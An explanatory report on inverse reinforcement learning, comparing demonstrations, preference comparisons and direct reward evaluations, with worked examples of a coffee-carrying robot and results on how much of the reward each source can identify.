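# Combining demonstrations, preference comparisons and direct reward evaluations in inverse reinforcement learning

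## What are demonstrations, comparisons and reward oracles?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from how they behave. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing an agent might do, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. In IRL, the algorithm is given behaviour, usually from a human expert, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Researchers have since extended IRL so that the algorithm can also use judgements about which of two behaviours is better, or figures for how much reward a behaviour earns.

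Inferring a reward function from human input is worthwhile because reward functions are hard to write by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and if the designer uses a simple approximation, the robot often maximises it without satisfying the person. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a car joining a busy motorway. A designer might give +1 when the car brings its speed closer to the traffic's and −1 when the difference grows. This reward leaves out the distance to the cars in front and behind, and the designer has to do more tuning for each such omission.

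### The decision process

Suppose a robot carries coffee from a kitchen to a desk. It can cross a pale rug, which takes two moves, or go through the hallway, which takes three. The standard way to describe such a task is as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (here kitchen, rug, near hallway, far hallway and desk), a set of actions, the probabilities of where each action leads, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

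Let the owner's reward be −4 for stepping onto the rug, because of spills, 10 for reaching the desk, and 0 for every other move. Let γ be 0.9. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as kitchen, rug, desk, and a fragment is any contiguous part of one. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with each later reward shrunk by one more factor of γ:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

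The rug route has a return of −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5. The hallway route has a return of 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so it is better despite the delay. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. The action value Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. At the kitchen door, Q is 5 for the rug and 8.1 for the hallway.

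In the classical form of IRL the learner knows all of this except the reward.

### Demonstrations

A demonstration is a trajectory from someone who the learner assumes acts well under the unknown reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem in the form that later work adopted, which is to extract the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they wanted to model how people and animals learn and to obtain reward functions for building artificial agents. A reward function is often a much shorter description of the task than a policy copied from the expert, and Arora and Doshi add that it remains usable after changes of environment that would make the copied policy useless.

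If the demonstrator is optimal, the Q of each demonstrated action must be at least as high as the Q of every alternative in that state. Suppose the learner is given rewards of 10 for the desk and 0 for the hallway, and observes one trip by the hallway. If x is the reward for stepping on the rug, the rug route has a Q of x + 9 and the hallway route has a Q of 8.1. So x + 9 ≤ 8.1, which means x is −0.9 or lower. The true value of −4 satisfies this, but so do many others. Ng and Russell used a linear program to choose among such candidates, favouring rewards that gave the observed policy the largest advantage over the alternatives.

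Strict optimality is a brittle assumption. If the same person goes by the hallway on Monday and over the rug on Tuesday, the inequalities from the two days leave only x = −0.9, the value at which the routes tie. A slip on Tuesday would have produced a precise and quite wrong answer. Most later methods therefore let the demonstrator err, with bad errors rarer than small ones. The usual formula is the softmax:

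P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum runs over all actions b available in s. The rationality coefficient β measures how closely choices follow the reward. With β = 1, the coffee carrier takes the hallway about 96% of the time, and with β = 0.1, only 58%. At β = 0, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows without limit, the demonstrator's choices approach optimal.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, took a Bayesian approach to this model. They put separate priors on the reward function and β, then sampled from the joint posterior. Despite the word "preference" in the title, nobody in their setting is asked which behaviour is better; the learner infers preferences from actions alone. The learner can outperform the demonstrator because it attributes some of the demonstrator's choices to noise and can then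 plan for the inferred reward without that noise. In randomly generated decision processes and mazes, averaged over 100 runs, the resulting policies scored better under the demonstrator's own reward than the demonstrator did, while three earlier methods on average did not. The test favoured the method, because the demonstrators were programs that followed a softmax policy, as the learner assumed.

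A second model of imperfect demonstrators works on whole trajectories. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from summary features of the demonstrated paths, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. Many probability distributions over paths reproduce the average features of the demonstrations. They chose the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing beyond those averages. When the outcomes of actions are certain, it has a simple form:

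P(trajectory) = exp(return) / Z

Here the return is undiscounted, and Z is the sum of exp(return) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal return are equally likely, and a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its return.

The trajectory model can disagree with the action-level softmax. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good roads from A to B, two of which share their first stretch and then fork. At A the driver sees two options of equal value, so the action-level model gives half the probability to the lone road and a quarter to each of the others. The trajectory model gives each road a third. One can reconcile the two models by having the learner value a state at the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the values of all continuations, instead of at the value of the best one. Two roads of value v then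 count as v + log 2, so the first choice splits two to one in favour of the fork and each road gets a third. IRL researchers call these "soft" values.

To test the model, the same researchers fitted it to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 77.3% for the action-level model and 72.4% for a model that picks the fastest road. The gains are statistically significant but small, and speed alone evidently predicts much of what taxi drivers do. The 2008 formula is only an approximation when the outcomes of actions are uncertain. A later variant, maximum causal entropy, handles such cases by making each choice depend only on what has happened so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum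 Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

Economists had derived the same softmax in the 1980s from a different assumption. Rawat and Rust explain that in these models a person always picks the best option, but the choices look random to an observer who can't see everything that makes an option best. Because the formula is the same whether unusual choices are mistakes or have hidden reasons, choice frequencies alone can't show which explanation is right. Suppose the coffee carrier crosses the rug one day in twenty. If those crossings are mistakes, a robot that never crosses the rug is an improvement. But if the hallway floor was wet on those days and the learner couldn't see it, the robot fails to reproduce something the owner cared about.

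Learning from demonstrations has since been applied to far more data than that from 25 taxis. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Engineers there fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, which improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

### Comparisons

A comparison is a judgement of which of two or more trajectories is better. The standard statistical model goes back to Bradley and Terry's work of 1952 on ranking items from paired judgements. For trajectories A and B with returns G(A) and G(B), it reads:

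P(A preferred to B) = exp(β G(A)) / (exp(β G(A)) + exp(β G(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (G(A) − G(B))))

For a given β, the probability of choosing one route over the other depends only on the difference between their returns. With β = 1, the owner of the rug, shown both routes, picks the hallway with probability 0.96. This is the same probability as for the demonstrator at the kitchen door, because a softmax over two options is a Bradley-Terry model. If she minded the rug only a little, so that the route across it returned 8.0 and the hallway 8.1, she would pick the hallway with probability 0.52. Elo ratings in chess are used in the same way, to predict the chance of a win from the gap in points between two players.

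Earlier work had learned rewards from comparisons, but only on small problems or with hand-made features. Christiano and colleagues used a neural network as the reward function. As the agent acts, the program cuts pairs of clips one to two seconds long from its behaviour, and a person says which clip is better, that the two are equal, or that they can't be compared. The program then adjusts the network's parameters to make the recorded answers more probable under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agent trains on the updated reward, and the cycle repeats. The researchers departed from the textbook formula by summing rewards over a clip without discounting and by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The second change allows for people pressing the wrong key at some constant rate however obvious the answer is, whereas the plain formula implies that mistakes vanish as the gap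 in return grows.

In simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on about 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games with 5,500 comparisons were more mixed. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward function, from 900 comparisons given in under an hour. The same method, with pairs of written answers instead of video clips, became an established way to train language models, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

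### Reward oracles, and other things called oracles

In computer science, an oracle is a black box that answers queries. In the reward learning literature, the word refers to sources that give at least two very different kinds of answer. In this report, a reward oracle answers a query about a behaviour with a reward value, which is what "direct evaluation" means.

The most direct reward oracle is a step oracle, which takes one transition and returns its exact reward, such as −4 for kitchen to rug. A return oracle takes a trajectory or fragment and returns only the total reward, such as 5 for the whole rug route. Christiano and colleagues used a return oracle in a side experiment, where they fitted the reward network by least squares to the true total reward of each clip instead of to comparisons.

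People can also act as reward oracles, though less exactly. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define a rating as a score from 1 to 10 for a fragment of behaviour, and train the reward model to minimise the squared difference between the score and the sum of the rewards it predicts for the fragment. They simulated the raters with a program that computed each fragment's discounted return, divided the range of returns into ten bins of equal width, and reported the fragment's bin, with random noise in some experiments. Even without noise, a rating of 7 only places the return within a bin, and the bins depend on the fragments used for calibration. Ratings are coarse and noisy, but they still count as direct evaluation because each one assigns a number to a single behaviour.

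Verifiers are also reward oracles, but narrower ones. A verifier is a program that checks an output, for instance by running tests on code or matching a final answer against a known solution. Robotics has a similar goal-based reward, which is 1 if a state accomplishes the goal and 0 otherwise (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). A checker for the coffee task might test whether the cup is on the desk. It would reliably detect delivery, but it would pass both routes because it doesn't check the rug or anything else the owner cares about.

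A simulated teacher that answers comparison queries provides comparisons, not direct evaluations, even though it has access to the true reward. Researchers use such teachers to run experiments without paying people. They take a task whose reward they know, hide that reward from the learner, and have a program use it to answer the queries. Christiano and colleagues call their program a "synthetic oracle"; it adds up the true reward in each of two clips and picks the clip with the higher total. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021), the program returns 0.9 if the first trajectory has the higher sum, 0.1 if the second does, and 0.5 for a tie. These numbers are labels for the pair, and the label is 0.9 whether the first trajectory leads by a little or a lot. If the returns are 8.1 and 5, the learner is told only which trajectory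 has the higher return.

The looser usage is common. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies "oracle" to any source, such as a human labeller, that gives indirect information about the reward. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) defines a "comparison oracle" that takes two trajectories and returns a preference that depends on a reward the learner cannot observe. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026), "oracle feedback" consists of preference labels. In an unrelated use, an algorithm has "oracle access" to a planner that solves any decision process it is given.

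| What the word refers to | Query | Reply | Direct evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step oracle | One transition | Its exact reward | Yes |
| Return oracle | A fragment or trajectory | Its exact return | Yes |
| Human rater | A fragment or trajectory | A score, such as 1 to 10 | Yes, with noise |
| Verifier | An output or end state | Pass or fail, or a score | Yes, for what it checks |
| Simulated teacher | Two trajectories | The better one | No |
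| Human labeller of pairs | Two trajectories | The better one | No |
| Planner | A decision process | A good policy | No |

### Why a learner might want more than one

Counting the possible answers gives a rough idea of how much information each source can convey. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, and less when the learner could have guessed it. A rating from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits. A demonstration of fifty moves, with four actions to choose from at each move, could carry 100 bits, but most moves are predictable from the ones before, so the real figure is far lower. An exact return can carry as many bits as it has binary digits.

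These kinds of feedback rank differently by the effort they require. A person must be able to do a task to demonstrate it, and Christiano and colleagues point out that people cannot do this with a robot that has many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. Few people could steer a one-legged robot through a backflip, but anyone can tell which of two attempts came closer, and the contractors in that study needed three to five seconds per pair. People find it harder to give consistent scores than consistent comparisons. A person also cannot practically score everything when an agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Verifiers take little effort per query, but they exist only where a program can recognise success.

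The better choice can also depend on how much feedback is available. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared how far different kinds of feedback narrow the set of possible rewards. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations narrowed it most, because each one shows a preference for one trajectory over many alternatives, while a comparison adds a single constraint. With unlimited data, comparisons narrowed it more than demonstrations did, because they can rank trajectories that no good demonstrator would produce.

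That suggests starting with a demonstration and refining with comparisons. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports a test of roughly this approach on four simulated tasks, with 100 randomly drawn true rewards for each set-up. Learners given one demonstration and 15 comparison questions recovered the reward markedly better than those given only the 15 questions, and the gap was widest after the first few answers.

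## How much of the reward can each source reveal on its own?

A source may not fully determine the reward, no matter how much data the learner collects. In the coffee example, one trip by the hallway showed that x, the reward for stepping on the rug, is −0.9 or lower. If the owner always acts optimally, a thousand more such trips would reveal nothing more about x. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what the most common sources leave undetermined, assuming unlimited data and a learner whose model of the person is correct.

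We can treat a source as a function f from the true reward R to data. For demonstrations, f(R) is a policy. For Bradley-Terry comparisons, it is a table that gives, for each pair of trajectories, the probability that the first is preferred to the second. A sensible learner ends up with some reward R′ for which f(R′) = f(R). The rewards that satisfy this equation form the feasible set, and the differences among them are the source's ambiguity.

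The learner's use of the reward can also be written as a function, such as g(R), the set of optimal policies under R. If every reward R′ that produces the same data as R, so that f(R′) = f(R), also has g(R′) = g(R), the learner can pick any reward in the feasible set and still find an optimal policy. The ambiguity is then harmless for that purpose. Similarly, if the data from source A would be enough to compute the data from source B, A leaves no more ambiguity than B.

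### Changes to the reward that leave the data unchanged

Skalse and colleagues describe each source's ambiguity by listing the changes to the reward that would leave that source's data the same. In their setting, a reward R(s, a, s′) can depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′.

The best-known change is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

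The potential Φ can assign any number to each state, except that it must be 0 at states where the task ends. Shaping gives the agent extra reward for entering a state and takes it back when the agent leaves.

Suppose a task has three states in a row (start, middle and end), with only one possible move from each of start and middle, and γ is 0.9. If the two moves have rewards of 1 and 2, the return is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. If they have rewards of 1.9 and 1, the return is 1.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.8. Shaping with a potential of 1 at the middle state turns the first pair into the second, because it raises the reward for entering the middle by 0.9 and lowers the reward for leaving it by 1. A return oracle that evaluates the whole trajectory gives 2.8 in both cases, however often the learner queries it. A step oracle gives either 1 or 1.9 for the first move, so one query distinguishes the two reward functions.

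Shaping changes the return of a fragment of n moves from G to G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), because all the potentials between the two ends cancel in the sum. Over a full trajectory, γⁿΦ(sₙ) vanishes, either because the task ends or because γⁿ shrinks towards zero, leaving only the starting state's potential. Shaping is zero-initial if Φ(s₀) = 0 for every possible starting state, and then no full trajectory's return changes. It is k-initial if Φ(s₀) = k for every possible starting state, which lowers all full returns by k and keeps the differences between them the same.

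Another change, S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average:

E[R′(s, a, S′)] = E[R(s, a, S′)]

Here S′ is the random next state. Suppose the −4 for stepping on the rug is an average, because half of all crossings spill coffee, with a reward of −8, and the other half have a reward of 0. Rewards of 12 for a spill and −20 for a clean crossing also average −4. They reward spills over clean crossings, the opposite of what the owner wants, but the expected reward for stepping on the rug is the same. If an outcome has zero probability, redistribution can set its reward to any value.

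An optimality-preserving transformation keeps the same actions optimal and need not preserve anything else. R′ qualifies if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R′(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal in s under the original reward. Ψ(s) is the new value of state s. It can be any number, and a suboptimal action can fall short of it by any amount. Changing the rug's reward from −4 to −1 is an example, since the hallway remains the better route.

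The other two changes are simpler. Positive scaling multiplies the reward by a constant, R′ = cR with c > 0. A mask lets the reward take any value on a set of transitions X but keeps R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) outside X. The relevant masks cover impossible transitions, which have zero probability, or unreachable ones, which no trajectory from a starting state can include.

### What stays open for each source

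The table lists what would remain unknown about the reward even with unlimited data from each source, assuming the learner knows β and γ. A lottery is a gamble over trajectories, such as a coin toss between two of them. The step oracle's row follows from its definition, and the other rows come from theorems by Skalse and colleagues.

| Source | What stays open | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
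|---|---|---|
| Step oracle | Any transition the learner never asks about | Yes, after a query for every possible transition |
| Exact returns of all fragments | Impossible transitions | Yes |
| Exact returns of full trajectories | Zero-initial shaping; unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of all fragments | Impossible transitions | Yes |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of full trajectories | k-initial shaping; unreachable transitions | Yes |
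| Comparisons of lotteries over full trajectories | k-initial shaping; positive scaling; unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of all fragments | Positive scaling; impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of single rewards and keeps zero at zero | Not always |
| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | At least k-initial shaping, positive scaling and unreachable transitions; more in some environments | Not always |
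| Softmax or maximum causal entropy policy | All potential shaping; S′-redistribution | Yes |
| Trajectories sampled from such a policy | The same, plus unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any optimality-preserving transformation | Yes |
| Trajectories sampled from that optimal policy | The same, plus nearly all rewards in states it never visits | Yes |

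A demonstrator's mistakes are informative if the learner knows β. With β = 1, the softmax coffee carrier takes the hallway 95.7% of the time. The log odds, log(0.957/0.043) = 3.1, equal the gap in Q between the two routes. The hallway has a Q of 8.1, so the rug has a Q of 5, and x = 5 − 9 = −4.

That calculation assumed the learner was given the other rewards. Without them, a policy determines little of the reward function. In a grid of 100 squares with four actions, a reward function assigns a number to each of the 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state. S′-redistribution leaves only the 400 expected rewards, one for each state and action. Shaping then removes another 100, one for the potential of each state. The remaining 300 numbers are exactly what a softmax policy contains, since it has three free probabilities in each of the 100 states.

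The optimal-policy rows rest on the generous assumption that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time, so the learner can treat any action it never sees as worse. If an unseen action might be just as good, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour.

The row for Bradley-Terry comparisons of fragments looks almost too good, since comparisons seem to fix the actual reward. The proof compares a single move with an empty fragment, which contains no moves and so has a return of 0. If P is the probability of preferring the move, then

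R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) log(P / (1 − P))

In practice, researchers ask people which of two clips is better, not whether a clip is better than no clip. Christiano and colleagues, for example, showed people pairs of clips of the same length. With equal lengths, adding a constant to every reward raises both clips' total rewards equally, so the answers don't change.

Adding the same constant to the reward for every transition can change the best policy only if trajectories can differ in length. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe a grid where each step towards a goal has a reward of −1. If the learner's reward is 2 higher on every transition, each step earns +1 and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Preferences between equal-length clips cannot distinguish these two rewards. In their experiments on grids where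 episodes end at a goal, the standard method performed extremely badly with both simulated and human preferences until they added a fix for this problem. They suggest that the problem may partly explain why researchers often force every episode to have the same length.

Language models have a version of the same problem. Raters usually compare two answers to one prompt, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding a separate constant to the rewards for each prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. This is more ambiguity than k-initial shaping allows, because Skalse and colleagues also compare trajectories from different starting states, which forces all the constants to be equal. The extra ambiguity is harmless when a model only has to choose among answers to a given prompt, but it matters if someone treats the scores as absolute, for instance by rejecting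 every answer that scores below 3.

### Why noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones

Someone who always picks the better trajectory reveals only the order of the returns (ordinal information). Under the Bradley-Terry model, how often a person picks the worse trajectory also reveals how far apart the returns are (cardinal information).

An example from Knox and colleagues shows why the learner may need to know the distances between rewards. An agent can choose a safe action with a reward of 0, or a risky one that is equally likely to win w or lose 10. The risky action is optimal if w is above 10. But a person who makes no mistakes prefers winning to safety, and safety to losing, whether w is 11 or 9. So the learner can't work out which action to take, even from infinitely many of these comparisons.

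Now suppose the person makes mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry model with β = 0.1. She prefers the win to safety 75.0% of the time if w is 11, and 71.1% of the time if w is 9. A learner that knows β can work out w from this percentage, but it needs about 500 answers to the same question before the difference between the two percentages reaches twice the standard error. With β = 1, she would make the wrong choice about 2 times in 100,000 if w is 11 and 12 times if w is 9, so the learner would need tens of thousands of answers. The more reliable a person is, the harder it is to measure large gaps from her mistakes.

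With limited data, the estimate may not exist. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites the classical condition for a fixed set of items: the graph of comparisons must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of recorded wins leads from every item to every other. If one item wins all its comparisons, raising its estimated reward always improves the fit, so no finite value is best. Even when the condition holds, the data determine the rewards only up to a constant.

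The cardinal information also depends on the form of the noise. If the person presses the wrong key 10% of the time, she picks the better option 90% of the time whether it is better by a little or a lot, so the learner gets only ordinal information. Subtler differences in the noise change the distances the learner should infer between rewards. Suppose she prefers A to B 75% of the time and C to D 96% of the time. Under the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between C and D is 2.9 times as large as the gap between A and B. If her errors instead follow a normal distribution, it is 2.6 times as large. The choices alone don't show which curve is right for those two pairs.

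If β is unknown, the learner can estimate β times each reward gap but not the gap itself, so the scale of the reward is also undetermined. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a similar result for a model in which every answer has its own noise level. Adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying all rewards and noise levels by the same positive number, leaves every preference probability unchanged. The paper also proves that absolute judgements can determine both the constant and the scale if the learner knows how likely each answer is to be judged above each of two fixed thresholds.

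Comparisons of lotteries give cardinal information even if the person never makes mistakes. The learner can ask whether she prefers the safe outcome to a coin toss between winning w and losing 10, and her answer shows whether w is above 10. By varying the odds, the learner can measure any gap in return as a multiple of any other. Lottery comparisons cannot determine the scale or the zero point, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility. Skalse and colleagues proved that for rewards these two ambiguities correspond to positive scaling and k-initial shaping.

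Noiseless comparisons can fail to reveal the reward even when the outcomes of actions are certain, as Knox and colleagues also proved for clips of a fixed length. In the coffee task, a perfect judge who compares single moves ranks reaching the desk first, an ordinary move second and stepping on the rug last. Her ranking would be the same if the rug's reward were −0.5 instead of −4. Yet at −0.5 the rug route returns 8.5 and beats the hallway. Two-move clips also rank the same under both rewards. Only comparing the complete routes, which differ in length, would reveal the difference.

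Exact ties are an exception, because they can reveal proportions. Skalse and colleagues give an example with two actions whose rewards are 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the smaller reward twice gives the same return as taking the larger one once, so a judge who reports that tie reveals the ratio between them. This is why the table's entry for noiseless comparisons of fragments varies with the environment.

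### Which sources are nested

In a fixed environment, we can order several of these sources by how much ambiguity they leave about the reward. The exact returns of full trajectories determine every Bradley-Terry probability, so returns leave no more ambiguity than comparisons. Those probabilities determine the returns up to a constant, and therefore the reward up to k-initial shaping and unreachable transitions. This information determines how a softmax demonstrator would behave from any starting state, so comparisons of full trajectories leave no more ambiguity than sampled softmax demonstrations. Softmax demonstrations leave no more ambiguity than optimal demonstrations, because a softmax demonstrator's most frequent action in each state is the optimal one.

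The differences along the chain can be large. The task with the start, middle and end states has only one full trajectory, so comparisons reveal nothing, but a return oracle would at least reveal that trajectory's return of 2.8. In the spilled coffee example, comparisons reveal more than demonstrations. Someone comparing a spill with a clean crossing will usually prefer the clean crossing if the rewards are −8 for the spill and 0 for the clean crossing, and the spill if they are 12 and −20. A demonstrator behaves the same way in both cases, because she can only choose whether to step on the rug.

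Some pairs of sources don't fit into such a chain, because each source reveals something the other doesn't. An expert who states the Q of each action can separate the rewards (1, 2) from (1.9, 1), because the move out of the middle state is worth 2 under the first and 1 under the second. Exact returns can't separate them, because the return is 2.8 in both cases. But exact returns can separate the two sets of spill rewards, which the expert's answers can't. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either does alone.

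This ordering applies only to unlimited data, so it doesn't conflict with Larian and colleagues' finding that demonstrations have an advantage when queries are few. The ordering also assumes that people compare every possible pair of trajectories, including very poor ones that no real study would show them.

### When the leftover ambiguity is harmless

If the goal is only to find an optimal policy for the environment that produced the data, nearly every source in the table is enough. Potential shaping lowers the Q of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays best. S′-redistribution doesn't change Q, and positive scaling multiplies every Q by the same positive number. Noiseless comparisons are the exception, because changes that preserve only the order of rewards can make a different action optimal.

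Reinforcement learning often stops short of the best policy, so a practical learner may also need a reward that ranks imperfect policies correctly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling. Softmax and maximum causal entropy demonstrations therefore reveal the whole ranking. Optimal demonstrations don't guarantee it, except in a trivial environment with one state and two actions.

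Suppose the robot can also reach the desk through the garden, which takes five moves and returns 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.6. The hallway is best whether the rug's reward is −4 or −1, so optimal demonstrations are the same in both cases. But the rug route returns 5 if the rug's reward is −4, which is worse than the garden, and 8 if it is −1, which is better. A robot that has failed to learn the hallway route could easily choose the wrong alternative.

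### Why a learned reward can fail in a new environment

A reward that is fully adequate in the original environment can be badly wrong in a new one. This matters because one reason for learning a reward instead of copying a policy was to be able to use it when the environment changes. Economists use estimated rewards this way too. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish car owners' preferences under very high taxes on new cars, then used the estimates to predict what would happen under lower taxes.

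Suppose the owner buys a cup with a lid, which cuts the chance of a spill from one half to one tenth. With the true rewards of −8 for a spill and 0 for no spill, stepping on the rug now has an expected reward of −0.8. The rug route then returns −0.8 + 9 = 8.2, slightly more than the hallway's 8.1. Rewards of 12 for a spill and −20 for no spill explain the old demonstrations equally well, but they give stepping on the rug an expected reward of −16.8, because the lid makes the rewarded outcome less likely. A learner that inferred these rewards would therefore avoid the rug.

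Skalse and colleagues proved that this error has no limit. For any choice of expected rewards for the actions whose outcome probabilities have changed, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and has exactly those expected rewards in the new environment. The rewards for each such action must satisfy one linear equation for the old probabilities and one for the new. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the two equations always have a common solution. The result covers any source whose data can be calculated from Q, including all the demonstrations in the table.

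Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. If the outcome probabilities change at all, even for one action in one state, the feasible set contains two rewards whose difference in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1.

They illustrate the problem with a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to land on the square directly to its right, the one diagonally up and to the right, or the one diagonally down and to the right. One possible reward pays 1 wherever the agent lands. Another pays −3 for landing directly to the right and 3 for landing on either diagonal. Both average 1, so moving right is equally attractive under either reward. On a grid that isn't slippery, the agent always lands directly to the right and earns 1 under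 the first reward but −3 under the second.

These are worst cases, and a learner that favours simple rewards would probably not conclude that the owner likes spills. Skalse and Abate point out that such a preference can help if the true reward is likely to be simple too. Another way to limit the damage is to assume that the reward depends only on the state and action, which rules out S′-redistribution by itself. But they show that shaping and redistribution can still combine into the change

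R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s)

The average in this formula uses the old probabilities, so the change can still affect which policy is best under new ones.

Exact returns and Bradley-Terry comparisons transfer better to new transition probabilities. They rule out redistribution of reward among outcomes that the learner can observe, and the shaping they still allow preserves the optimal policies whatever the probabilities are. A reward learned from either source therefore stays reliable in a new environment if every transition there was also reachable in the old one and the discount factor is unchanged. Comparisons of spilled and clean crossings would have prepared the robot for the lid, but not for a staircase that it had never been able to reach.

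Even exact returns measured at one discount factor may not identify the best choice at another. For example, we can add a direct move from start to end, with a reward of 2.2, to the earlier task with start, middle and end states. With γ = 0.9, the route through the middle returns 2.8 under both (1, 2) and (1.9, 1), so it is the best choice. If a robot reuses the reward with γ = 0.5, the same route returns 2.0 under (1, 2) and 2.4 under (1.9, 1), so the robot should take the direct move only under (1, 2). Exact full returns at γ = 0.9 can't distinguish these two rewards, however many are collected. A step oracle's answers involve no discounting, so they remain correct for any γ.

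## What does combining sources add?

A learner with several sources can discard any reward that conflicts with at least one of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) build a general method on this idea in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat each piece of evidence as a constraint on the reward, and the rewards that satisfy it form its feasible set. The feasible set for all the evidence is the intersection of these sets, so adding evidence can only shrink it or leave it unchanged.

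In the table, J(π) is the expected return of a policy π under a candidate reward, J* is the highest expected return any policy can reach under that reward, and G is the return of a trajectory.

| Evidence | Rewards that fit it |
|---|---|
| An optimal demonstrator follows π | J(π) = J* |
| A demonstrator who follows π falls short of the best by at most t | J(π) ≥ J* − t |
| The shortfall is between L and U | L ≤ J* − J(π) ≤ U |
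| An errorless judge finds B at least as good as A | G(A) ≤ G(B) |
| A Bradley-Terry judge prefers A to B with probability q | G(A) − G(B) = (1/β) log(q / (1 − q)) |
| A return oracle gives A the value y | G(A) = y |

The row with L and U comes from *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025). Lazzati and Metelli do not list oracle values, but their framework accepts any exact statement about the reward. Their example is that one action earns 80% of the return of some trajectory.

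A return is a weighted sum of rewards, so comparisons and oracle values are linear constraints on the rewards. A demonstration gives one linear constraint for each policy that the demonstrator could have followed instead. Everything in the table except the lower bound L therefore produces a convex set. A computer can efficiently find the largest or smallest value of any return over such a set.

In the coffee example, the owner's trip through the hallway showed that x, the reward for stepping on the rug, is at most −0.9. Suppose she also says that the garden route, with its return of 6.6, is better than the rug route. Then x + 9 ≤ 6.6, so x is at most −2.4, and the hallway trip adds no further information. A guest then crosses the rug, and the owner says that this route was at most 4 worse than the best one. That gives x + 9 ≥ 8.1 − 4, so x is at least −4.9. Perfect demonstrations could not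 have set this lower limit, however many there were. If a return oracle then reports that the rug route's return is 5, x must be −4.

### When a second source helps

With unlimited data, two sources together leave strictly less ambiguity than either one alone if and only if neither source's data determine the other's. The "if" part is Theorem 4.1 of Skalse and colleagues. Suppose the data from source X don't determine the data from source Y. Then some change to the reward alters Y's data but not X's, so adding Y to X lets a learner detect this change. The same argument works with X and Y swapped. The "only if" part holds because a learner that can calculate Y's data from X's learns nothing new from Y.

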